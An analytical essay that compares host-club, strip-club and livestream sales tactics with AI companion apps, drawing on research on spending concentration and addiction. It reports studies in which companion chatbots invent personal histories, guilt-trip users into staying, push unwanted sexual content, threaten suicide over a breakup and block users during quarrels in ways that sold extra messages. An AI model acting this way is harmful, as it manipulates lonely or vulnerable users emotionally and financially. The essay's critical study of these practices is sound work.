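Customers help to build the performance. According to *Buying the Girlfriend Experience* (2011), a client gets full value only if he gives the escort emotional intimacy and sexual pleasure as well as money. For *Escort Clients' Sexual Scripts and Constructions of Intimacy in Commodified Sexual Relationships* (2018), Jones and Hannem interviewed 14 men who hired escorts. They argue that earlier accounts neglected what the encounters meant to the clients, and they criticize Milrod and Monto for treating a client's wish for mutual enjoyment as a burden on the worker. The wish can surely be both sincere and a burden, because an escort whose client wants her to enjoy herself has to show him that she does.

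Frank's regulars worried constantly about whether dancers were sincere, and had elaborate systems for identifying those who were. According to Salon's summary of her findings, a typical regular thought the man at the next table was deluded but believed that his own dancer really liked him. Foreword Reviews' *G-Strings and Sympathy* attributes the men's visits and spending to this belief that they matter personally to one dancer. Yet Frank also told Salon that for the men who loved their wives, the club was "real enough to be exciting" but still a fantasy. Hall reports a similar mixture among telephone callers, who knew they were paying for a fantasy, though some were dismayed when they began to suspect that the voice didn't belong to a beautiful young blonde.

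Telling a customer that the worker is paid is therefore a weak remedy, because he can believe both that she is paid and that she likes him. The disclosure confirms what he already knows but doesn't give him a reason to doubt that she likes him, since paid workers do sometimes like their customers. If Laurelton's clubs had posted a notice at the door saying that the dancers were working for money, each regular could have agreed with it and still thought himself the exception.

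Telling customers about the methods might do more. A man who learns that dancers keep a second invented name, which they confide as if it were real, has less reason to treasure the name he was given. After her book came out, Frank received many emails from men who had recognised themselves in it and realised they were just like the other customers. They had evidently learned something that paying for dances had not taught them. It is unknown whether they then spent less, and they may not be typical customers, since they chose to read an anthropologist's book about strip clubs.

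### The same cues from a chatbot

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) looked for comparable behaviour in chatbots. They interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI when they were between 18 and 25. The interviews lasted about an hour, and 13 participants then shared excerpts from their chats in an optional diary study. Chen and Hiniker sorted the chatbots' behaviour into three groups.

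They call one group "manufacturing intimacy". A 20-year-old woman who felt lonely while travelling sent her AI companion a photograph of her surroundings. It recommended a nearby Hunan restaurant, which did exist, and later said it had eaten there on a business trip with colleagues. She knew the story was invented but still stopped feeling lonely.

"Fostering co-dependency" describes chatbots expressing needs of their own or pressing the user to keep talking. When a 24-year-old man wrote that he was tired of studying, the chatbot replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He stopped talking about his studies and asked the chatbot what was worrying it.

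Chen and Hiniker class jealousy, unwanted sexual content and provoked quarrels as "violating relational boundaries". One woman's AI companion kept turning conversations towards sex. When she objected, it replied that sexuality was part of its nature. Another companion, on Character.AI, threatened suicide when its user wanted to break up.

Several of these cues require effort or sacrifice from a human worker. A dancer who remembers a regular's bad week has had to listen to him, and a host who stays late gives up sleep. A companion app can easily store a detail and bring it up again, and one chatbot in the study told its user, in effect, that it had all the time in the world for him. Yet a 23-year-old woman whose companion recalled small things she had mentioned days earlier felt that it genuinely cared about her, interpreting the cue as she would have interpreted it from a person.

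Some participants were moved by a chatbot's affection even though they knew it was an AI. A 22-year-old man sent ChatGPT photographs of the terrible staff meals at his job, and it replied that it wished it could cook for him. He said that they both knew "she" was virtual and that he was deeply moved anyway. *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality* (Bhat, 2025), which includes a survey of 344 Character.AI users, cites earlier studies that also found people responding emotionally to AI they knew was not human. Some laws now require a label identifying the character as AI, but the label would have given this man no new information.

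Other users were less sure. The woman whose companion remembered small details asked whether it would find her if it came into the real world. It promised to, and she concluded that it probably loved her. Another participant's chatbot insisted that its existence was "simply the truth". A reminder might help these two, but they would have to weigh it against many contrary messages. Limiting what the character may claim about itself would address the contradiction more directly.

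### Did anyone design it to do this?

Chen and Hiniker's evidence can't establish their repeated claim that the companions "are designed" to hold on to their users. They recruited through online forums and by contacting people who had posted publicly about their relationships, and they acknowledge that some participants may have been unusually committed users. They saw only the passages that participants chose to share. They also had no internal documents, product tests or staff interviews from any company, so they couldn't determine why the software wrote what it did.

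Some of their own examples suggest other explanations. Six of the sixteen participants used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, and the message about being abandoned once life improved came from a ChatGPT user. A product sold mainly for other tasks may write like a needy partner because it is continuing a romance the user set up. Another user made the character that threatened suicide, basing it on a figure from a book who had a mental illness. Bhat found that searching Character.AI for "boyfriend" brought up popular characters labelled "Murderer Boyfriend" and "Aggressive, possessive boyfriend". Some people evidently seek possessiveness, although the woman whose character threatened suicide hadn't read the book and had thought he was a gentleman.

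Another example comes closer to showing a commercial motive. The 23-year-old woman said that her companion would angrily block her during arguments, and that she had to win it back. This quickly used up her free daily messages, and she then had to pay for more. The company made money from the quarrels, but it may not have planned them. If outside researchers had the company's logs, they could check whether quarrels were more common among users with a daily limit than among those who had already paid for unlimited messages.

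### The worker's life outside the role

Hall also quotes the training manual's reminder to operators that "you are not your character on the phone." Human workers try to preserve that distinction. Frank's dancers used invented names partly to protect their identities and private lives. One of Hall's operators disliked calls in which she could say only "yes, sir" and "no, sir", but admitted that she got a lot of dishes done during them.

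The separation isn't complete. Andy said that callers' contempt for women "filters over to *you* if you're not careful", and some dancers came to care about their regulars. But the separation still limits what a customer can get. The dancer goes home, and Hall's operators could turn down a request or hang up. Clients who want the bounded authenticity that Bernstein described depend on these limits, because a worker with a life of her own has reasons to end the evening.

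A companion app has no shift to finish and no home or family to keep from the customer. It can invent them, as the restaurant story shows, but the invented business trip doesn't hide a real private life. Whether such software feels anything is an open question, but even if it does, it has no time off to protect unless the company provides it. Any limit on its availability therefore has to come from the company, the user or the law.

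Displaying limits can also be part of the product. When one of Hall's operators hangs up on an abusive caller, she gives up the income from the rest of the call, so he has some reason to think she means it. When the AI companion blocked the 23-year-old woman, however, the company could charge her for the extra messages she sent trying to win it back.

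## How spending is raised step by step

A customer who believes her host likes her may still spend very little. The host and the club earn more if her bill grows each month, and hosts in Tokyo have described in some detail how they make that happen. *The Art of Seduction and Affect Economy* (Takeyama, 2008) reports on fieldwork between 2003 and 2005, mostly at a club with over 90 hosts that Takeyama calls Fantasy. For four months she sat in a corner of the club almost every night, interviewed hosts while they waited for customers, and met some of the customers alone.

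A later CNN story shows the same methods from the customer's side. It describes Yu (not her real name), a 41-year-old clinician and divorced mother of two, who first went to a host club in Kabuki-chō in January 2023 and ended up owing it 25 million yen, about $165,000. The story rests on her own account, but most of it closely matches what hosts had told Takeyama two decades earlier.

### From a video to the first bottle

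Yu had watched the host's YouTube videos for two years before she met him. In the early 2000s, hosts mostly looked for customers by stopping well-dressed women with expensive handbags on the street. A video reaches thousands of women for the same effort, and a viewer who comes to the club has already chosen her host and feels she knows him. Hosts built these audiences during the pandemic, when their clubs had to close.

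The first visit is cheap. Takeyama paid 5,000 yen for hers, which bought some mineral water and a bottle of spirits that sold for about $7 in shops. This was roughly five times the retail price, but she felt she had got a bargain because she compared it with the club's usual charge of more than 20,000 yen. The club gives up little beyond the hosts' time by offering the discount, and the customer learns to think of 20,000 yen as the normal price of an evening.

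Several hosts introduce themselves to a newcomer, and if she comes back she chooses one of them as her host. Switching to another can be difficult. Lisa, a 33-year-old customer of a suburban club, soon preferred a different host but had to wait three months, until her own host quit. Restricting switches stops hosts from poaching each other's customers. It also means that everything a woman spends counts towards one man's sales, so she has a reason to care how he is doing.

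Personal messages and small treats come next. Yu's host wrote after her first visit to ask when he could see her again, and was soon taking her to restaurants and talking about a trip to Disneyland. A host who pays for dinner makes the relationship harder to read, because in the club the customer always pays. One woman in her fifties spent far more at the club than her host spent on her, but she told Takeyama that he must think her special because he had invited her out and picked up the bill.

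### How control passes to the host

Yu's host told her that she was his girlfriend and promised her a ring, and she believed him. People in the trade call this pseudo-romance. Ryu, a veteran host at Fantasy, told Takeyama that a host at first does whatever the customer wants so that she will like him. Once he is sure that she has fallen in love, he gradually takes control, taking care that she doesn't notice. A capable host, Ryu said, can then get her to give him money, cars or watches willingly.

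The host gains control of the relationship as the customer comes to have more to lose than he does. A new customer can walk out and try another club, while the host badly needs her sales. Once she has fallen in love, losing him would hurt her a great deal, but he has other customers. The writer Nakamura Usagi, who spent 15 million yen (about $150,000) at her favourite host clubs in 2001, said, "If you fall for him, you lose." She said that the customer governs the relationship at first and can't tell when the host takes over.

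Like Nakamura, Sachiko spent an extreme amount. A widow in her forties, she had spent more than $600,000 from her husband's life insurance on a host called Hikaru by 2005. She had thought flirting with hosts was stupid until a friend took her to Fantasy after a year-end party. Hikaru told Takeyama that he only pretended to be in love with Sachiko. He was grateful to her and sometimes felt bad about pretending, but he reminded himself that it was a job.

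Hosts at Fantasy avoided asking for money directly. Yoshi, a 24-year-old host, would phone a customer, say he was worried because he hadn't seen her lately, and ask her just to show her face. If he was desperate, he told her that she was the only person he could turn to and that his sales were a little short that month. If she later complained about the expense, he would say that he had never asked her to spend anything. Yoshi thought the indirect request also pleased her, because a man who shows her his weakness seems to be treating her as special.

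Ryu said that "coercive measures never work" because a woman will not come to the club unless she wants to see her host. His judgement was practical rather than moral, since the customer owed the club nothing when she left and might never return if her host bullied her.

Sex could also depend on spending. Yoshi said he would sleep with a customer if she asked and was spending a million yen a month. Early in his career he slept with a wealthy woman in her fifties, who then doubled her spending and made him his club's top seller. Takeyama points out that hosts may improve such stories afterwards, since a host is unlikely to boast of sleeping with a customer who then spent nothing.

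### Rivals, rankings and champagne

Daisuke, one of Fantasy's ten best-selling hosts, said that a customer who has her host to herself all evening spends less because she sees no competitor. If her host leaves her with the junior hosts for a while, she wonders whose table he is at and orders a bottle to bring him back. If she doesn't know that a bottle will bring him back, the junior hosts suggest ordering one.

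The economist Gordon Tullock analysed contests of this kind in 1980, and a simple version of his model shows why a second customer is so useful to the host. Suppose two women would each value a host's company for the whole evening at *V* yen, and he divides his time between them in proportion to what they spend. A woman who spends *x* while her rival spends *y* comes out ahead by

V · x / (x + y) − x

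She does best to keep ordering until one more yen spent on drinks brings her only one yen's worth of extra time, which happens when V · y / (x + y)² = 1. If both women reason this way, each spends V/4. If the evening is worth 200,000 yen to each of them, each spends 50,000 yen and gets half of his time. They would also have split his time equally if each had ordered one cheap drink, and a woman with no rival could have had the whole evening for the price of that drink.

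If a whole evening with the host is worth V to each of *n* customers, the model predicts that they will spend V(n − 1)/n in total, so ten customers would together spend 90% of V. The model assumes that the women stay sober and want only the host's time. They may well spend more than it predicts in a club where everyone is drinking and some customers are in love.

The sales ranking extends this rivalry over a whole month. Fantasy posted a chart of its hosts' sales and updated it weekly, then daily in the last week. Top sellers started work later and received bundles of banknotes at a monthly meeting. A host with few sales earned 4,000 yen a night, and the club deducted 5,000 yen if he had no customer on a Sunday. This gives a host with few sales a strong reason to promise a customer whatever will bring her in. In The Independent's *Japan cracks down on ‘host bar’ culture after accusations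 of predatory behaviour*, a 27-year-old host called Yajo said that pressure to rank leads many hosts to make false promises of marriage.

Customers follow the ranking too. CTV News reports that many women saw their host's rise as proof that their money had not been wasted. Nakamura said she could not measure her own worth as a woman or a writer in numbers, but felt her value rise when her host moved up. The ranking also gives customers a monthly deadline. Each contest starts from zero, so a customer who made her host number one in May has to do it again in June.

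Customers spend the largest sums on events. Takeyama describes a television programme about Kazushi, a 26-year-old host who had lost several customers and with them his top ranking. He flew to Niigata for a day to see a company owner in her late twenties, who bought him a 450,000-yen suit. Two weeks later she came to his birthday party in Tokyo, where staff set out fifteen $1,000 bottles of Dom Pérignon for a champagne tower, a pyramid of glasses about four feet high. She spent more than two million yen in cash that night, and he became number one again. Television picks the most spectacular nights, but birthdays also raised earnings at Fantasy, where top hosts made $10,000 to $20,000 in most months and typically $30,000 to $50,000 in their birthday month.

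### The tab

Many hosts encourage customers to leave the bill open for weeks, CNN reports, which lets a woman keep spending after her cash runs out. Her debt can grow without her seeing the total. Prices are also often hard to find. When Tokyo police inspected 176 clubs in December 2023, they found violations at three-quarters of them, mostly for not displaying drink prices clearly or for keeping menus out of sight.

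A club can afford to lend to people a bank would turn away because most of each debt is the club's own mark-up. Suppose, using invented figures, that a bottle costs the club 10,000 yen and sells for 100,000, and that the host receives half the price only when the customer pays. The club then breaks even if it collects one such debt in five (0.2 × 50,000 = 10,000). A bank that lent the customer 100,000 yen would need to get nearly all of it back.

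When Yu could not pay, her host said he would take care of the debt and she would have to repay him. When she said she didn't know how, he told her to go abroad for sex work and said she could earn eight million yen a month. She worked shifts of more than ten hours in Japan, Macau and Hong Kong, and he released her from the debt after she had repaid most of it. She was still doing sex work when she spoke to CNN, because she had other bills and heavy credit card debt.

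Ryu's rule about coercion therefore holds only for a customer who can stay at home without consequences, and Yu could no longer do that once she owed 25 million yen. The debt is to the club or the host rather than to a lender, so the person demanding repayment may be the man she thinks of as her boyfriend. Some hosts also profit from how customers raise the money. Police say these hosts introduce indebted customers to brokers who place them in the sex trade, and a 2025 Japanese law bans payments for such referrals.

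Akemi, a customer in her early forties, said she became a sex worker without anyone demanding it. Over eight years she spent more than 100 million yen (nearly $1 million) on a host called Seiya, whom she hoped to marry. She wanted to save him when he confided that he was short of his sales target, and she also wanted to outspend his other customers. She told Takeyama that she earned $5,000 one month and spent $3,000 of it on him, then earned $10,000 the next month and spent $8,000. Her income had doubled, but she still had $2,000 left for everything else because the share she spent on him had risen from 60% to 80%. Seiya left her when he opened his own club.

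The number of customers who end up in serious debt is hard to estimate. Tokyo police arrested 140 people for alleged prostitution in Kabuki-chō in 2023, and 40% of them said they were working to repay host-club debts. Some may have given that reason to look less guilty. The Independent reports 2,776 consultations with police about abusive hosts across Japan in 2024, or fewer than three for each of the country's roughly 1,000 clubs. But many women are too ashamed to tell anyone, as Yu was. A host called Narumi said the vast majority of customers have nothing to do with the debt problem. He may be right, although he has an interest in saying so.

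### What the customers say they bought

Takeyama calls what happens in the clubs mutual seduction, in which hosts and customers flatter each other to get something they want, and she doesn't describe the women she met as dupes. Megumi, a 31-year-old mother of three, had been going to Fantasy once a week for about three months and typically spent 20,000 yen a visit. At home she felt that people saw her only as somebody's wife or mother, while the hosts used her first name and noticed her clothes. She knew the compliments might be lies, but she thought them better value than a beauty salon. Her husband knew about the visits and asked her to be back by five in the morning.

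Fumi, who ran her own lingerie business, wanted romance that would fit around her work. Her host, Daisuke, spent 100,000 yen on a summer kimono to match hers for a fireworks display, and that evening she ordered a 600,000-yen bottle of whisky at the club. If he kept half of that, he made 200,000 yen after paying for the kimono. He told Takeyama that he was only pretending to love Fumi. Fumi believed that he liked her, but she admitted that she preferred another host, whom a friend had already designated.

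The host doesn't always keep control, either. A customer persuaded Akira, one of the top sellers, to quit hosting in return for an apartment and a bar of his own. Once he had left the club, she stopped trying to please him, grew more demanding and then ended the relationship. He lost the apartment and the bar and went back to hosting. Ryu's explanation was that women won't pay for a man they can easily see every day.

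These accounts deserve weight, but they come from a particular group. The club let Takeyama stay only until one in the morning, and the customers before then were mostly businesswomen, housewives, office workers and wealthy widows. The later shift served mainly young hostesses and sex workers, who had less to fall back on if they overspent. Yuki, a married woman who spent about $10,000 a month and was one of the main informants, eventually told Takeyama that everything she did with her husband, host and friends was a performance and a lie, and Takeyama realised that this included their interviews.

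The clientele may also have changed since then. In an AFP report carried by CTV News, the head of a Kabuki-chō charity said the main customers used to be successful businesswomen, but girls "with no place to be" increasingly go to the clubs to feel accepted. Other customers still describe an enjoyable night out, including a 34-year-old IT worker who goes to liven up a mundane life. Megumi could stop at 20,000 yen because she had a budget, a curfew and a family who expected breakfast, but hosts use the same methods on women who have none of these.

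### Livestreams rank the givers

Livestreaming platforms encourage the same kind of rivalry with smaller purchases. Viewers buy virtual coins and spend them on gifts, which on TikTok range from a rose costing about a cent to animations costing hundreds of dollars. Each gift appears on every viewer's screen, and TikTok also shows who has given the most during the broadcast.

Host clubs officially rank the hosts, so a customer sees her own position only through her host's. Livestreams rank the customers, so a viewer in second place can see whom he has to beat. Tullock's model fits livestreams closely, because a viewer pays for his gifts whether or not he finishes first, and the broadcaster gains from every gift. Some platforms add short, timed contests in which two broadcasters compete for gifts, much as hosts compete in the last week of the month.

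The ranking also makes large gifts look normal. A viewer who thinks $20 is a lot to give a stranger may feel differently when the three people at the top have each given $200. Big givers might spend as much without a list, since some are rich and others are fond of the broadcaster. But Chinese regulators ordered platforms to remove the lists in 2022, so they evidently thought the lists affected spending.

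### Five companion apps

Rauh and colleagues looked for comparable sales methods in companion apps. They chose five apps from a list of more than 130: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. These had the most users among the apps that sell customisable characters for simulated relationships. One researcher signed up to each app, tried the free features, bought a little in-app currency and a subscription, tried the paid features and then went through the steps for cancelling. The researcher also left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what notifications it sent. Two team members then separately marked up the recordings of everything after sign-up and compared notes.

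The number of dark patterns they logged ranged from 50 in Nomi to 63 in Replika. Across all the apps, 87 concerned information, such as a price that appeared only after the user had tried a feature, and 100 concerned the way an app presented choices. The other 89 included many pop-up advertisements. These totals are at best a rough guide, because an app with more screens has more places for a dark pattern to appear, and a tiny "X" button counts as much as a hidden price.

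All five apps used in-app currencies, which make it harder to keep track of the real money spent. They also leave users with small amounts of currency that are worthless elsewhere, which gives them a reason to return and perhaps buy more to reach the price of an item. Linky gave out its daily reward on the subscription screen, so users would see the offer each time they collected their coins. It also let them spend currency on randomly drawn cards of varying rarity, which Rauh and colleagues class as gambling.

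Linky, Paradot and Replika also assigned a level to the relationship itself. In Paradot, users earned "relationship points", and higher levels in such systems unlocked features including greater "intimacy" with the character. Yoshi's million-yen rule was similar, but only spending counted towards it. If conversation alone raises the level, the system encourages people to stay longer rather than to pay more. Paradot also charged directly for some closeness. The app notified the researcher that the character was forming memories, then offered an upgrade when the researcher clicked to view them.

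Affection scores are older than AI companions. In *Tokimeki Memorial*, a Japanese dating game from 1994, the characters' fondness for the player rose and fell with his choices. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI added an animated companion called Ani to its Grok chatbot. Her affection score rose as users talked to her, and reporters who raised the score far enough unlocked a more revealing outfit.

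Replika also used its character to sell. The character appeared in the background of the subscription screens and expressed pleasure when the user bought things for it. A host is also pleased to receive a suit, but he can use the suit, while the character gets nothing it can use and the company keeps the money.

### Which stages have a counterpart

| Stage in a host club | Closest counterpart in companion apps |
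|---|---|
| Flirting and videos online | Advertisements that promise a partner or friend |
| Cheap first visit | Free use, with charges for extras |
| Personal messages | Notifications from characters, dozens a day in Linky |
| Pseudo-romance | Characters that express closeness and longing from the first conversations |
| Rivalry with other customers | Leaderboards of users in Linky, based on how much they use its features |
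| Host's sales ranking | Relationship levels in Linky, Paradot and Replika |
| Champagne event | Purchases for the character, without an audience |
| Open tab | None found so far |
| Sex work to repay the debt | None found so far |

The early stages match well, but rivalry between customers is much weaker with AI companions. A host's attention is scarce because he can sit at only one table at a time. Software can talk to every customer at once, so the company would have to create a shortage, for instance by limiting free messages. Most users also talk to their character in private and never see what anyone else has bought.

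The audit can't show whether spending rises over time, as it does in the host-club cases, because Rauh and colleagues used new accounts for a short period. To find out, researchers would need purchase records that follow the same users for at least a year after their first payment. A few large bills, such as the $10,000 that one married man spent on a virtual girlfriend, show only that some people spend that much.

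No companion app is known to let users buy on credit or to pursue them for repayment. Rauh and colleagues mention neither practice, but their checklist had no question about credit. The apps generally take payment in advance, by card or through an app store, so the company has no unpaid bill to collect. A user can still go into debt to pay for an app, but she will owe the money to her bank or card issuer, which can charge interest or take her to court. Yu instead owed money to the man who had called her his girlfriend, and he told her how to earn it.

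## Heavy users, dependence and wellbeing

Megumi, the mother of three who went to the host club Fantasy once a week, would have spent about a million yen a year if she had kept going that often. The writer Nakamura Usagi spent 15 million yen at host clubs in 2001, about fourteen times as much. Host clubs don't publish how their revenue divides among customers, so there is little evidence beyond cases like these. Companies that sell attention online record every payment, and researchers and investors have seen some of their figures.

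### How few customers supply most of the money

The clearest measurements are of app purchases in general, not companion apps specifically, so they serve only as a benchmark. *iPhone's Digital Marketplace* (2017) covers 15 months of spending inside iPhone apps. Most people spent $20 or less, while 2.4% spent more than $1,000. The top 1% of buyers accounted for 59% of spending, the top 10% for 84%, and the bottom half for less than 2%.

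Livestreaming comes closer to paid affection. *Who Reaps All the Superchats?* (2025) examines the audiences of VTubers, performers who appear on screen as animated characters. Of the 6.75 million viewers in the study who wrote at least one live chat message, 7.96% had bought a Superchat, a paid message that stands out from the others, and 12.65% had bought a membership. More than 80% had spent nothing, and viewers who never chatted probably paid even less often.

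Spending was also very unequal among the people who bought Superchats. The usual measure is the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone pays the same amount and close to 1 when one person pays nearly everything. For most VTubers it was around 0.6 or higher, and it levelled off at 0.8 to 0.9 for those with the most paying viewers. If spending follows a Pareto distribution, a curve economists often use for high incomes, a Gini index of G implies that

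share of the top 1% = 0.01^((1 − G) / (1 + G))

On this curve, the top 1% of payers account for about 32% of total spending when the index is 0.6 and 60% when it is 0.8. The 60% is very close to the iPhone figure, though real spending may not follow the curve exactly.

Surveys can make paying look much more common than payment logs do. In *You Watch, You Give, and You Engage* (2018), 66% of the Chinese livestream viewers who responded said they had sent paid gifts. The platforms and countries differ, but keen viewers are also more likely to fill in a questionnaire about livestreaming, while payment logs include people who chatted once and never came back.

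The figure in circulation for OnlyFans is weak. A press release, OnlyGuider's *Men Spend $48.52 on OnlyFans Models, but Only 4.2% of Subscribers Pay*, describes data on about a million subscribers. Its revenue total of about $2 million matches the number of payers multiplied by the $48.52 average, but the release also reports 58.9 million transactions, which would make the average payment three and a half cents.

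The company's own totals don't fit the 4.2% either. According to Think Insights, OnlyFans' parent company reported $7.22 billion of spending for the 2024 financial year and 377.5 million fan accounts opened to date, or about $19 an account. If 132 million people paid in 2025, as Eastern Eye reported, then up to 35% of accounts were paying, about eight times the share in the press release. The 4.2% may be right for the accounts OnlyGuider looked at, but it is poor evidence about the whole platform. The filed totals yield only averages, and no academic study appears to have reported how spending is distributed among OnlyFans customers.

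Academics have measured inequality among sellers, which is separate from inequality in spending among fans. *Inside the x-rated world of "premium" social media accounts* (2020) found that 96.4% of performers on FanCentro, a site that sells access to performers' private social media accounts, earned nothing in the period studied. A site could have a few rich performers and still earn its money evenly from a large number of fans.

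Very few companion-app users seem to pay. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* reports that in 2025 Character.AI had 20 million monthly users and revenue running at about $30 million a year, mostly from a $9.99 monthly subscription. Even if all that revenue came from subscriptions, it would mean about 250,000 subscribers, or 1.25% of users. MiniMax, the Chinese company that runs the companion apps Talkie and Xingye, reported about 1.77 million paying users and an average of 27.6 million monthly users for the first nine months of 2025. That is 6.4%, but the figures cover all of the company's consumer products, including a video generator. MiniMax's filing also appears to count payers over nine months and users by the month, so the share paying in any one month was probably lower.

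Use can be concentrated among a few people even where everyone who pays is charged the same. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, studied about 6,000 of the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Software labelled their conversations for signs of emotional use, such as affection or requests for support, so no researcher had to read them. Most of these users rarely or never showed a given sign, but the top tenth showed it regularly, and a few showed it in more than half of their conversations.

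### What a company can afford to lose

If an app's sales were distributed as in the iPhone data, the top tenth of buyers would provide 84% of its revenue. If a new feature annoyed all the other buyers so much that they stopped paying, the app would lose 16% of its revenue. It would make up that loss if the remaining buyers spent 19% more (1 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 1.19). A company that charged a flat subscription would lose 90% of its revenue if the same share of customers left.

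A business that sells gifts, credits or champagne can therefore profit from a change that most of its customers dislike, if the most attached customers spend more because of it. The lifetime-value formula doesn't show this because it is based on an average customer. Average ratings and satisfaction surveys are also a poor check on such a business, because the people who supply most of the money are a tiny part of the sample.

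The biggest spenders aren't always the same people, though. In the iPhone data, 68.4% of the biggest spenders over the whole period ranked in the top 1% in half of the months or fewer, because they spent in bursts. A company that drives away ordinary customers therefore also loses future heavy spenders. Livestreaming platforms also need viewers who never pay, because a gift on display is worth less when nobody is there to see it.

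### Who the heavy spenders are

Research on men who pay for sex gives only limited support to the common assumption that heavy spenders are lonely. In *Ordinary or Peculiar Men?* (2014), Martin Monto and Christine Milrod used a national survey in which about 14% of American men said they had ever paid for sex and about 1% had done so in the past year. They found that men who had paid differed only slightly from men who hadn't, and that no peculiar quality set customers in general apart. Men who hired escorts online did differ greatly from other men, but the respondents in the same researchers' survey of The Erotic Review's users stood out for education and income, which suggests that being able to afford an escort matters a good deal.

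Researchers know much less about people who pay for online intimacy. In *Sexual Attitudes and Characteristics of OnlyFans Users*, Litam, Speciale and Balkin (2022) compared users with non-users in an American sample of 718, but they looked at demographics and sexual attitudes rather than loneliness.

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues (2024) found that 19.5% of Replika's App Store reviews mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT's. About 5% of the 3,201 companion app conversations they analysed contained an expression of loneliness. Those conversations lasted 34 minutes on average, compared with 18 minutes for the rest. A company that values users only by how long they talk will therefore value lonely users more, even if it doesn't know why they talk longer.

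Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users. Just under 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but about half described the characters in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Many users also have human company. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and found that 59.4% were in a romantic relationship. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. A third had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, which is too many to be an unusual group, though only 4% did so daily.

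None of these studies tests whether the loneliest users also spend the most. A lonely student may talk to a free character for hours and never buy anything, while the man who spent $10,000 on a virtual girlfriend was married. Testing this would require matching a company's payment records with questionnaires, which no published study of a companion app appears to have done.

### Attachment, habit and dependence

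Someone is attached to a companion when that particular companion matters to her and losing it would hurt. A habit is something she does without much thought on a cue, such as opening the app on the bus home. She is dependent when she struggles to cut down even when her use is harming her. Megumi may have had a habit of going to Fantasy on a certain evening and some attachment to the hosts, but with her budget and curfew she showed no sign of dependence.

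Companion apps may be less habit-forming than their daily rewards suggest. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial that assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or on human relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. However, participants did not choose their activity, and a companion that someone has picked, named and paid for may be more habit-forming than an assigned one.

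Dependence is harder to measure. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) use a questionnaire that other researchers adapted for ChatGPT from scales for internet and gaming addiction. It covers constant thoughts about the chatbot, lost sleep, neglected tasks, hiding one's use from others and turning to the chatbot to relieve anxiety. Suh and colleagues cite critics of such scales, who object to treating intensive use as a disorder without clear evidence of lost control, distress and harm. The objection is fair, since someone who uses ChatGPT all day at work may score highly on being absorbed in it without having a problem.

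Suh and colleagues also left out two of the original eleven questions because they overlapped with another scale in the same survey. These were about anxiety when the chatbot is unavailable and failed attempts to cut down. The question about failed attempts is closest to what most people mean by dependence, so their main score is better read as a measure of troubled use.

Dependence and loneliness don't always rise together. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely than other companion users but scored higher on problematic use. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, found that older people who used AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't, but that the more emotionally dependent of these users were lonelier. Both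 findings describe a single point in time, but they are a reason not to treat every regular user of a companion app as dependent.

### Becker and Murphy's model

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed that a good is addictive when past consumption makes a person value it more now. Their examples include cigarettes and cocaine, but also music, religion and other people. By this account, evenings with a host or a chatbot build up shared jokes, memories and familiarity that make the next evening worth more.

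A simplified version shows how use grows. Suppose that *h* hours with a companion in a given week are worth

(a + kS)h − h²/2 − ph − mS

to the user. Here *S* is the stock left by past use, *k* is how much the stock adds to the value of another hour, and *p* is the price of an hour in money or trouble. The last term is the harm that the stock does, for instance through neglected friends. A user who thinks only about this week chooses

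h = a − p + kS

hours. A fraction *f* of the stock fades each week and the new hours add to it, so next week's stock is (1 − f)S + h. If *k* is smaller than *f*, weekly use settles at (a − p) / (1 − k/f).

With a − p = 2, k = 0.25 and f = 0.5, a new user spends two hours in the first week, two and a half in the second and eventually four a week, although neither the price nor her character has changed. If the price then rises by one unit, her use falls immediately from four hours to three, and eventually to two as the stock shrinks. If *k* is at least as large as *f*, use keeps growing until she runs out of time or money. The model also explains why host clubs make the first visit cheap, since a discount on the first evenings builds the stock that makes later, more expensive evenings attractive.

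The person in Becker and Murphy's own model looks further ahead. Before she starts, she takes into account that an hour of companionship tonight will make next month's hours more enjoyable and will also add to the harm. If there is little or no harm, as with most friendships, growing attachment is good for her. If she becomes addicted to something harmful, it is because that still seemed the best life available to her, perhaps because she was already very unhappy.

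Becker and Murphy's model fails for people who want to stop and can't. Its consumer may regret her bad luck, but she never breaks her own plan and would never pay someone to lock her out of an app. She could not truthfully answer yes to the question about failed attempts that Suh and colleagues left out. In *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001), Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi kept most of the model but assumed that people give extra weight to the present. Suppose an evening with the app is worth 10 tonight and does 15 worth of harm later through lost sleep and missed friends. In the morning the user compares 10 with 15 and decides against it. At night she counts later harm at half, compares 10 with 7.5, and opens the app. She may do this every night even though her decision each morning is sincere.

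Both versions predict that use will grow with experience, so rising use can't show which one is right. Evidence that a person has tried and failed to limit her own use would favour Gruber and Kőszegi's version.

### Relief after a conversation

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether a chatbot relieves loneliness immediately by assigning people to spend 15 minutes talking with a chatbot, talking with another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness on a 100-point scale fell from 33.5 to 26.8 after the chatbot and from 38.4 to 31.3 after the human conversation. It rose from 41.2 to 46.1 among people who did nothing, and the small drop after YouTube may have been due to chance. The main analysis had only 54 people in the chatbot group and 46 in the human group, because it excluded about half of all participants for failing a comprehension question about the task. The results were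 similar when the researchers included most of those participants.

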